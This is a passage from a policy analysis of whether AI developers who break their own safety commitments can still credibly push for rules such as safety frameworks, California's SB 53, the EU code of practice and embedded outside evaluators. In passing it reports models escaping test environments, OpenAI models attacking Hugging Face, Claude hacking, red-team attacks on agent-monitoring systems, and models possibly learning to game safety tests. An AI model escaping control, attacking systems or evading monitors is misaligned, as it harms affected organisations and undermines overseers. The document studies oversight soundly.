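AI developers who accuse Chinese companies of copying their models face much the same retort, and their critics cite conduct that is recent and fairly similar. But participants in these experiments were judging their own government, and many presumably wanted to think well of it. Few people feel that way about OpenAI or Anthropic. Foreigners might also react differently from Americans. Chow, Levin and Atsushi Tago have studied people in third countries, but Chow lists that study as still under review. The experiments also measured support for condemning and punishing an offender, not for a rule that would bind the critic as well.

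### Why the outcomes differed

All the advocates in these cases had poor records, so their records alone cannot explain why some of the rules worked and others did not.

| | Enforcement | Substitutes | Cost to the advocate | Checks by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tobacco law** | A federal agency, slowed by lawsuits | No proven safer cigarette | Real, but offset by an advantage over rivals | Easy for packaging and advertising |
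| **Montreal Protocol** | National laws and trade restrictions | Available within a few years | Low, with a chance of profit | Measurements of the atmosphere |
| **Responsible Care, 1990s** | Almost none | Cleaner processes, at varying cost | Low for a member that changed little | Federal data on emissions, but none on most of the codes |
| **US criticism of other states** | Nobody can compel the United States | It could change its own conduct | None from the criticism itself | Leaks, journalists and fact-checkers |

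Enforcement seems to have mattered most. Governments bound DuPont's competitors as well as DuPont, so nobody had to rely on the company's good intentions. Responsible Care relied on its members' intentions, and dirtier companies joined and did not clean up any faster. The tobacco law falls in between because it bound every cigarette maker, but the industry could delay parts of it in court.

Outside checks were not enough without penalties. Throughout the 1990s, anyone could look up a chemical company's toxic emissions in federal records, yet the industry association expelled nobody. But a regulator cannot punish violations it cannot detect, so an AI law would need both outside checks and penalties. That would be harder to arrange than it was for CFCs, because AI developers hold the most important evidence.

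How much a rule cost its advocate was a poor guide to whether the rule worked. The most effective of these rules cost DuPont little and may have made it money. An expensive sacrifice helps outsiders judge whether a company is sincere, but sincerity matters much less once the law binds everyone. A safety law could therefore work even if critics show that Anthropic would profit from it.

Having a substitute to sell may be the hardest condition for AI developers to meet. DuPont's opposition weakened once it had one. A developer might similarly accept limits on its most dangerous models if it could still earn enough from safer ones. Philip Morris had no safe cigarette to offer and fought to keep nicotine in the product.

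Four well-known cases cannot prove any of this. Historians remember the Montreal Protocol because it succeeded, and other proposals may have failed early because nobody trusted their sponsors. Such failures would be the best evidence that inconsistency can prevent a rule from being adopted, but they are the least likely to leave a record.

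## Have AI safety standards spread despite inconsistent advocates?

Safety frameworks are the easiest to track over time of the rules that AI developers advocate, because companies publish them with dates and version numbers. One company had a framework in September 2023, and twelve had one by December 2025. By then the European Union had also made the idea official guidance, and California and New York had made it law. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause in February 2026, too late to have slowed most of this spread. But frameworks had spread even though companies had already missed deadlines and weakened their wording.

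### From one company to twelve

METR, a non-profit then called ARC Evals, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic published the first such policy that September and credited METR with originating the approach (Anthropic, 2023). METR sold no models, so the norm's first advocate had made no promises about them that it could break.

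Anthropic adapted the safety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. It placed its own models at level 2, which covered those that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but gave no more useful help than a search engine. Level 3 was for models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, and Anthropic had not yet written the higher levels. Each level required stricter safeguards, and the company was to pause training if its models advanced faster than its safeguards. It also promised not to release a level 3 model if expert testers found any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse.

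OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Both copied the central idea of naming dangerous abilities in advance, testing for them and tying safeguards to the results. Google called its version exploratory and aimed to fully implement it by early 2025, more than six months after publishing it.

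A few days after Google's announcement, companies at the Seoul summit promised to publish their own frameworks. Twelve of the twenty eventual signatories did. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing, including Mistral and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu. IBM only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung wrote a framework for AI that runs on devices.

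The most demanding commitments spread least. METR compared the twelve frameworks and found that all of them described safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a way to update the document. Eleven covered the security of model weights. Only nine set conditions for stopping a release, eight set conditions for halting development, and seven included a commitment to test models thoroughly enough to reveal their full abilities. Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI had no condition for halting development, although all four had promised in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks they could not keep within their thresholds. These counts cover only what the companies wrote, so they are not evidence of what their staff did.

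### From promises to law

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, protect them from attack, assess and reduce their risks, and report serious incidents. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025 but are broadly worded, so independent experts drafted a more detailed code of practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its safety chapter requires a developer, for example, to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that its model has not reached. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still show that it obeys the Act in some other way, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

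About 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, Euronews (2025) reported. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). xAI signed only the safety chapter, and TechInformed noted that no Chinese company had signed. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025).

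Meta had published its own framework five months earlier, so it accepted the idea when it could write the terms but rejected a version written by others. Kaplan's complaint about the code may still have been fair. Mistral, by contrast, had published no framework after Seoul but signed the code, which suggests that it acted because of a legal duty when a summit promise had not been enough.

California passed the first American law of this kind, SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine (2025)). A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework if it trains a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. It also may not make materially false statements about its compliance. The law makes a company's own promises enforceable but sets no minimum for what they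 must include. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), developers only have to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks.

Legislators had narrowed the bill to answer its opponents. They removed the requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered. They also stopped requiring developers to publish assessments of models used only inside the company, and let them send confidential summaries to a state office instead. They narrowed the definition of a critical incident too, so developers must report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI might not have had to report its models' attack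 on Hugging Face in July 2026, since nobody was hurt.

New York weakened its RAISE Act more. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred releases that posed certain risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to resemble California's law. The final version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, dropped the ban. By contrast, Illinois made outside evaluation compulsory in 2026. The table is based on a comparison by CSIS, an American research institute.

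| | EU code | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Outside evaluation** | Required, with exceptions | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used it | Same as California | Required |
| **Whistleblowers** | Basic measures, backed by a separate EU law | Protected | Dropped from the bill | Protected |
| **Time to report an incident** | 2 to 15 days, by severity | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same as California |

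The EU code exempts developers from outside evaluation if their model resembles one already considered safe or if they cannot find qualified evaluators. Industry had argued that requiring outside evaluation went beyond the AI Act. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the drafting on technical safeguards, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

Voluntary frameworks made these laws easier to pass, but they also limited what the laws contained. Brookings wrote that much of California's law "codifies practices that major companies already claim to follow". Legislators could therefore answer the objection that nobody could comply, but they couldn't give that answer for requirements that went further. California's law did go beyond its corporate supporter's proposal on one point, by including security measures. CSIS was surprised that the framework Anthropic recommended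 to legislators in 2025 had none, given how important it is for developers to protect their model weights.

In November 2026 the California governor's office announced recommendations under which the state, "not companies themselves", would set minimum standards and could order a dangerous model shut down (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Newsom had vetoed a bill containing a shutdown requirement in 2024, and none of the later state bills that CSIS compared had revived the requirement. The announcement cited dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped test environments, and compared leaving regulation to the companies to letting a fox guard a henhouse. Distrust of developers may therefore have strengthened the proposed standard, although the legislature has not yet passed it.

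### The "race to the top"

Amodei credits competition with spreading good practice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he says a company can show by example that responsible methods are possible, and that rivals will then copy them to win staff, customers and good publicity. He calls this the race to the top. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few candidates have done this, other companies almost always "become much more interested" in the practice.

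This mechanism is plausible because only a few companies compete for the same small group of researchers. But Amodei offers no figures, names no practice that spread this way, and has an obvious interest in the theory. Mowshowitz called the dynamic "cool" but doubted that it always conveys accurate information. A candidate who wants a job at Anthropic may praise its safety practices to fit in, and rivals may then overestimate how much these practices matter to recruits.

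Mowshowitz still mainly objects that Anthropic's progress speeds up the race to build more powerful models, and Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company can raise standards from second place, which weakens the case for staying in front.

The disagreement depends on how much copied safeguards reduce the risk of a catastrophe and how much a faster race raises it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the safeguards cut the risk by a fifth and the race then raises the remaining risk by a quarter. The risk is then 0.8 × 1.25 = 1 times what it was, so the world is no safer. Nobody has measured either effect. Published frameworks are evidence only about the safeguards, and they show only what developers have promised to do.

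### Imitation or government pressure?

Rivals may have adopted frameworks because Anthropic had one, or because governments were asking all of them to. For many of the later adopters, the timing makes government requests the likelier explanation. METR compared three frameworks in August 2024 and twelve in December 2025, and Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs shortly before the Seoul deadline. Anthropic was not acting in isolation either. The British government was urging developers to adopt such policies in 2023, which Anthropic noted with approval in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, and the company's level 2 safeguards overlapped heavily with what it had promised the White House.

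However, the Seoul commitments that governments asked for closely resembled the three frameworks OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already written, so those companies had little new to do. CSIS calls this process "coevolution", in which the same few companies and experts shaped each set of rules in turn. Bengio, for instance, campaigned for California's vetoed bill before he worked on the EU code.

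People also move between the groups that write the rules and those that must follow them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on putting California's law into practice, lists a co-author who has since joined Anthropic and an adviser who has joined OpenAI. Another co-author now works at the state office that receives incident reports. Through such contact, an idea can spread without any company consciously copying another.

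Several kinds of evidence would help to separate the explanations:

- **Practices that no government requested.** If rivals adopted one soon after the first company did, imitation would be the more likely cause.
- **Hiring records.** Amodei's account predicts that companies change a practice after candidates who care about it turn them down.
- **Companies in different labour markets.** Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates signed the Seoul commitments but probably compete less with Anthropic for staff. If they adopted the same practices just as quickly, recruitment would explain little.
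- **Periods of weak government pressure.** If frameworks kept improving after officials lost interest, companies must have had other reasons.

There has been no clean test of the last kind. Google strengthened its framework in September 2025 even though the American government had turned against AI regulation that year, but the European duties had taken effect a month earlier and may have influenced the change.

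If governments were the main cause of the spread, it would have mattered less whether developers had followed the rules they advocated. Amazon did not need to believe Anthropic was sincere to meet a deadline it had accepted from the British and South Korean governments. Finnemore and Sikkink's theory implies the same, since late adopters of a norm join for legitimacy and need not trust whoever proposed it.

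### Three theories of talk without action

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave the classic explanation for why policies spread faster than the conduct they describe. They argued that organisations adopt the structures society considers proper because doing so brings legitimacy and resources. When a structure gets in the way of the work, managers keep it for show, let staff carry on as before and discourage close inspection, a practice known as decoupling.

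If decoupling explained the spread of safety frameworks, companies would readily adopt the visible parts and resist outside checks. METR's counts fit this fairly well, as does the removal of audits from the laws in California and New York. But some companies did change their practice. Anthropic introduced costly safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, and OpenAI activated its own for a new agent in July 2025. A weak framework is also not always an example of decoupling. Amazon's framework has no condition for halting development, so staff who kept developing a risky model would not violate it, although Amazon could still be breaking the promise it made in Seoul.

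California's law addresses decoupling directly by requiring developers to comply with what they publish, but this also gives them a reason to publish less. Calvin complained that Anthropic's separate compliance framework left out binding provisions on internal use. If companies respond to the law by leaving out such provisions, it will bring policy and practice closer together partly by weakening the policy.

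In *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989), the Swedish organisation theorist Nils Brunsson proposed a more cynical connection between policy and practice than Meyer and Rowan, who described practice as merely failing to follow policy. Organisations face groups with incompatible demands, and can satisfy some with talk, others with decisions and others with action. In what Brunsson called organised hypocrisy, talk can make the opposite action easier, because it calms the people who would otherwise object.

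OpenAI promised a safety team 20% of its computing power but, according to reports, then refused the team's requests. If the reports are correct, this fits the theory. An organisation can also make safety commitments itself while its trade association opposes legislation. Google, Meta and Amazon signed the Seoul commitments, while the Computer & Communications Industry Association, to which all three belong, opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it. However, an association does not speak for every member on every bill, and its recorded position may predate the last amendments.

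Comparisons between companies give less support to Brunsson's theory about talk and action. If talk replaced action, the companies that talked most about safety should have done the least about it. But OpenAI and Anthropic scored highest in Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments, and Apple scored lowest. That study relied on what companies published, so its scores partly reflect talk. A better test would be whether a company takes more risks after a reassuring announcement than before.

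Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen took a more hopeful view in *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), an article about corporate social responsibility. They argued that companies should have some freedom to announce ideals they do not yet meet. An announcement raises expectations that employees and critics can then press the company to meet. On this view, punishing every gap between words and deeds would discourage companies from setting ambitious goals.

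California law has made some voluntary safety commitments binding. In 2023 a company could ignore its own safety framework without breaking any law. Large developers in California now have to follow the frameworks they wrote and report on a new model by the day they release it. In 2025, Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after release, and xAI published its report on Grok 4 six weeks after release. Both delays would probably be illegal today. But companies became legally bound to their frameworks only when legislators acted, and the law enforces only what companies chose to put in writing. It did not stop Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, which Anthropic did less than two months after the law took effect.

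OpenAI is now a useful test of the theory. The company opposed California's stricter bill in 2024. In June 2026 it published a federal blueprint that would adopt the main state safety laws nationally and then preempt the states, according to Khan. That August it asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). A company could sincerely want stronger state rules until a federal law replaced them. If OpenAI's public statements have begun to constrain it, the company should find it hard to oppose the outside oversight and shutdown powers that California recommended in November.

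### Does retreat spread too?

Companies might copy one another's retreats as well as their safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic gave itself permission to lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, and OpenAI added its clause about rivals in April. The thresholds in Meta's framework, as METR quotes it, depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so Meta's model might pass if similar help were already available elsewhere.

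The loosening looks like imitation of Anthropic, but as with the original spread of the standards, a shared cause could also explain it. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 gave every American developer a new reason to worry about being the only one to hold back, and they might have loosened their frameworks whatever Anthropic did.

Other changes went against the trend. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, but the September version of Google's framework included a threshold for harmful manipulation. That summer OpenAI signed the EU code, which covers large-scale manipulation, so in Europe it accepted part of what it had just dropped from its own policy. To judge whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021. Because that baseline stays fixed even if rivals' models offer more help, this threshold is harder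 to erode than Meta's.

Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause is the most important case. Six months later, OpenAI had not followed and was still using its April 2025 framework, which required it to halt development at the Critical level. It also paused some training that summer, though only after its models had attacked another company. Six months is a short time for rivals to follow, and a fair test would compare every rival's framework clause by clause before and after Anthropic's decision.

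METR's *Published company policies* lists four more versions of Anthropic's policy after the February one. California's law still allows a large developer to weaken its framework, but it makes such changes easier to notice, because the developer must publish any materially modified version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

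## What makes an inconsistent advocate credible again?

A developer that has broken a promise or ignored its own advice often needs the same people's trust again soon, for example to win support for a bill. It can admit the breach, pay those it harmed, make a sacrifice now, give up the power to change its promises unilaterally, or let outsiders check what it does. Most research on these remedies concerns individuals or invented organisations, so it is only a rough guide to how a legislator would react to OpenAI or Anthropic.

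### Admitting the breach

Jordan and colleagues found that people did not think worse of someone for condemning a misdeed if that person admitted committing it too. But developers usually admit a breach after somebody else has exposed it, and an apology then works better for some lapses than for others. In 2004 the management researchers Peter Kim, Donald Ferrin and colleagues asked people to judge an accountant applying for a job who had once filed an incorrect tax return. An apology restored more trust than a denial if the accountant seemed not to have known the tax rules, but a denial worked better if the accountant seemed to have been dishonest. People apparently assume that a competent person can make a mistake but that an honest person would not cheat even once. Denial is still risky, because if proof of guilt emerged later, the accountant who had apologised was trusted more than the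 one who had denied it.

Companies therefore have a reason to describe a lapse as a technical mistake. Anthropic told Congress that a misconfiguration caused Claude's hacking, and blamed imprecise drafting for the preemption clause in its leaked bill. Both explanations could be true, but they deserve less weight than an admission that made the company look worse.

Deception makes trust much harder to repair. In 2006 Maurice Schweitzer, John Hershey and Eric Bradlow published an experiment in which people repeatedly chose whether to pass money to a partner, who could return a share or keep it all. Trust collapsed when the partner kept the money, but recovered after several rounds of fair play. If the partner had also lied, trust never fully recovered, even after an apology, a promise and the same run of fair play. On this evidence, a company that openly drops a promise should recover trust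 more easily than one that leaves the promise in place but ignores it.

An admission is also more useful if the company says what it will do differently. In October 2026 Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled its letter to Congress and its draft bill better. But Mowshowitz understood him to mean that a company in Anthropic's position should expect to make some errors. Expecting errors is sensible, but it gives an ally little idea of which ones will come next.

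### Compensation

In 2015 the psychologists Daniel Effron and Dale Miller found that people thought advice against a misdeed less hypocritical if the adviser had suffered for doing the same thing. A drunk driver who was badly hurt in a crash, for example, might seem better placed to warn against drinking and driving than one who always got home safely. This fits Effron and colleagues' later argument that observers condemn inconsistency when they think the speaker is claiming an undeserved moral benefit, because someone who has suffered for the misdeed seems to be claiming less of that benefit.

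Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors should, on this view, have made its complaints about copying easier to accept. Five months later, when Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude, critics instead cited the settlement as evidence of hypocrisy. Perhaps the penalty seemed too small, since $1.5 billion is 0.15% of the value of a trillion-dollar company. Anthropic had also agreed to pay only after the authors sued, and only for pirated books. Paying people whom no court was likely to help, such as the owners of websites it had scraped, would be better evidence of a change of mind.

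Compensation cannot repair every breach. If a company releases a model before finishing its safety tests and nothing goes wrong, it has exposed many people to risk but has no obvious victim to pay.

### Costs now and promises that bind

A developer can also make a sacrifice now, as Anthropic did when it paused releases in November 2026. The money-passing experiment suggests that a series of smaller sacrifices may restore more trust than a single large one. But even a long series is evidence mainly of the company's present interests, and a developer that can easily wait while it leads the market may stop doing so once it falls behind.

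To reassure people about that future, a company has to make its promises harder to change. It could agree by contract not to weaken its safety framework without an outside body's consent, or deposit money it would lose if it broke a promise. Suppose breaking the promise would earn the company $1 billion, and outsiders would detect the breach half the time. The deposit would have to exceed $2 billion for the expected loss, half the deposit, to be larger than the gain. If outsiders detected 90% of breaches, just over $1.1 billion would be enough, so better checks make a binding promise cheaper to offer.

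A company seems more likely to regain trust if it accepts constraints voluntarily. In 2005 the researchers Kazuya Nakayachi and Motoki Watabe reported that people trusted an organisation more after something had gone wrong if it offered to accept monitoring and penalties, but not if others had forced it to. A developer that waits for Congress to act may miss its chance to regain trust, though a law would make that trust less necessary.

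Binding promises have a disadvantage in a field that changes this fast. When Anthropic revised its scaling policy, it said that some of the safeguards it had promised might be impossible for one company to implement alone. An outside body with a veto could have allowed that change while refusing others, but Anthropic would have had to persuade people who did not share its commercial interests. Antitrust law would make it risky to fill that body with rivals.

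### Disclosure that others can check

Wang and colleagues, who scored companies on the White House commitments of 2023, recommended three changes for future commitments. Each commitment should state a specific goal and the evidence that would show the company had met it. Each should suit the company that makes it, because a promise to secure model weights means little from a firm that builds few models. Companies should also have to publish proof, for example a report six months later listing what they did for each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway.

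OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power shows how much the first and last of these would help. Under such a rule, the company would have had to report how much computing power it had secured by July 2023 and how much its safety team received each year. Anybody could then have calculated the percentage the team received.

Anthropic already publishes an overview of how it meets its voluntary commitments, arranged by subject. Such a page is useful, but the company chooses what to include, and some of the most important evidence is too sensitive to publish. For example, a detailed description of a developer's defences against spies would help spies get past them. Outsiders have to inspect this kind of evidence inside the company.

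### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to its employees'. He wanted them to check whether the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished models. He thought nobody could verify a commitment about the pace of development without these evaluators.

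METR, the non-profit that introduced the idea of safety frameworks, was his example and the first evaluator to get access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that this access had begun. The company was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's models had attacked. Anthropic's criteria require evaluators to be expert enough to notice when a test has gone wrong. Evaluators should also own no shares in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally.

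Six METR employees received company laptops, desks and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic gave up any right to veto them. Anthropic can still demand redactions in categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legal advice and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. But Anthropic decides whether information falls into one of the categories (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

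By early December the arrangement was about seven weeks old. METR had published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report and the heavily redacted assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up. The terms of that assessment predated the October announcement and gave Anthropic a much broader right to redact, so METR's next report should be a better test of the new terms. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aimed to publish a plan for government support of such evaluators by 15 December.

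Amodei's commitment was new mainly because it was meant to be permanent. Shorter visits by outside researchers had already found faults. METR's *Updates* records that one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI, with similar results. In the spring, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning.

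### The dispute over METR's independence

Three days after Amodei's essay appeared, the newsletter writer SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR could not hold Anthropic to account. Gyges quoted METR's admission that some of its staff had "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shared a building with some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would normally have to withdraw from the audit.

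Gyges also objected to METR's size and finances. METR had about 35 employees, so the six at Anthropic were roughly a sixth of its staff, while Anthropic employed thousands. METR refused cash from AI companies but accepted free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. Gyges also traced an indirect connection between METR and Anthropic through Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders had invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient had funded a programme at RAND that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspected that the money had been meant for METR all along, but conceded that this could not be proved.

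Gyges's last objection was that Anthropic could withdraw METR's access at any time. The terms announced a month later protected METR's right to publish, but METR still worked in Anthropic's offices by invitation.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, compared the AI Evaluator Forum's 19-page standard, which evaluators wrote for themselves, with policies in medicine and science. The standard's checklist covers employment by the developer at the time of the evaluation, but not a job that ended last month or an offer for next month. The journal *PNAS* asks about interests from the previous 48 months. One person who assessed Anthropic's research speed for METR was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet METR could still correctly answer "No" to the employment question. Karpf had predicted something similar in September, after seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level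 jobs at around $400,000 a year.

METR disclosed the job talks when it published its assessment, which is how Bak-Coleman found them. Disclosure lets readers discount a finding, but it does not remove the evaluator's temptation to please a future employer. Panels that write American heart guidelines compromise by letting a member with ties to an affected company join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations concerned. METR could similarly let a staff member who has applied for a job at Anthropic explain the company's systems to colleagues but not help write the conclusions.

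METR answers doubts about its independence mostly through its published policies. It says that accurate and impartial assessments are its highest priority, and that it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest. It takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations made by their employees or at their direction. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so no developer could easily cut off its funding. The funding rules address direct payment, but they do little about friendships and do not cover donors who have money invested in AI companies.

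METR's record is better evidence of its independence. In May 2026, it publicly concluded that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its claim that the danger from automated research was very low (METR, 2026). An evaluator that wanted only to please Anthropic would probably not have published that, and Anthropic still invited METR into its offices five months later. But a few critical reviews are not enough to tell what METR would do if a finding could delay a valuable model and METR might lose its access as a result.

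Evaluators disagree about payment. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that they should be paid fairly, as in more established industries. An evaluator that charges can grow with demand but depends on its customers, while one that refuses payment depends on donors. Neither approach produces better tests. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, warned that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature because nobody has settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and training may simply teach models to do well on the existing tests. Even an evaluator with no conflicts of interest would have to rely on judgement, which the public can assess only if it sees the evidence.

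### Bank examiners and a standards body

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who also work inside the companies they oversee but have very different powers from METR's team.

| | METR at Anthropic | American bank examiners |
|---|---|---|
| **Basis for access** | The company's invitation | Federal law |
| **Who chooses them** | The company | The regulator |
| **Who pays** | Donors, plus free use of models | The regulator, often from fees that banks must pay |
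| **What the public sees** | Published findings, with redactions | Very little |
| **Power to force changes** | None | Orders and fines |

The fees banks pay for supervision offer a way to resolve the argument about payment, because banks help fund their examiners but cannot pick them or stop paying over a finding they dislike. American law also makes senior examiners wait a year before joining a bank they supervised. A similar rule would have ruled out the job talks at Anthropic.

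METR has one advantage over bank examiners because it can tell the public what it found. Examiners mostly report in confidence, so outsiders have to trust the regulator to act, and sometimes it acts too late. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors when it collapsed in March 2023. Similarly, a legal right of access would not have helped METR much if nobody had to respond to its findings.

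*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), citing CNN, reports that in September 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing a standards body of their own that would test advanced models before release. The talks began before Amodei's essay and grew out of a July proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that American brokerages fund and a federal agency supervises. It can fine brokers or expel them from the industry. Without similar government backing, an AI standards body would look more like the early Responsible Care programme, in which the chemical industry wrote codes and expelled nobody.

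Elon Musk suggested that developers test one another's models, including those of leading Chinese companies. Rivals have the expertise and reason to look for faults, but they also have reasons to exaggerate what they find and to learn each other's secrets. The same problem could arise with a paid evaluator with ties to a rival. Goodfire, which OpenAI named as an embedded assessor in November, had received an investment from Anthropic in 2025. Bak-Coleman notes that this does not show Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, but thinks the evaluators' standard should forbid such control as well as require disclosure.

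Somebody has to act on the test results, whoever does the testing. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that evaluators "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wanted common measurement methods, a way to report failed checks to outsiders, and a duty to fix the problems evaluators find.

### A test for a developer's proposal

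A legislator or a possible ally cannot wait years to see whether a company has reformed. They can ask four questions about the proposal in front of them:

1. Does the rule bind the company that proposes it?
2. Does it cost that company something?
3. Can outsiders check whether the company complies?
4. Would the rule survive a change in the company's interests?

In his September essay, Amodei called on governments to make "other frontier companies" accept embedded evaluators, as Anthropic was doing voluntarily. A law written in those words would bind Anthropic's rivals and leave Anthropic free to withdraw. He probably did not intend this, but legislators should make sure the law covers every leading developer on the same terms.

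As it stands, the request would require little new from Anthropic, because the company has already given METR access. Legislators could find out how much more it would accept by adding a duty to give the regulator an unredacted copy of each report. Anthropic refused to give such a copy to a British parliamentary committee on 4 December, so supporting that duty would be a real concession. But requiring little of Anthropic would not be a reason to reject the law, since the Montreal Protocol worked although it cost DuPont little.

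Outsiders can check part of Anthropic's current conduct. METR can publish its conclusions and object to redactions, but Anthropic decides whether a redaction fits its permitted categories. A regulator or a judge could make that decision instead.

The voluntary arrangement fails the fourth question because it lasts only as long as Anthropic wants it to. A law could meet that test if it gave evaluators a right of entry, paid them from a compulsory fee and let a regulator fine any developer that shut them out. Anthropic's proposal on government support, due on 15 December, is meant to cover access, funding and independence. Allies can then check it for each of these provisions before deciding whether to endorse it.
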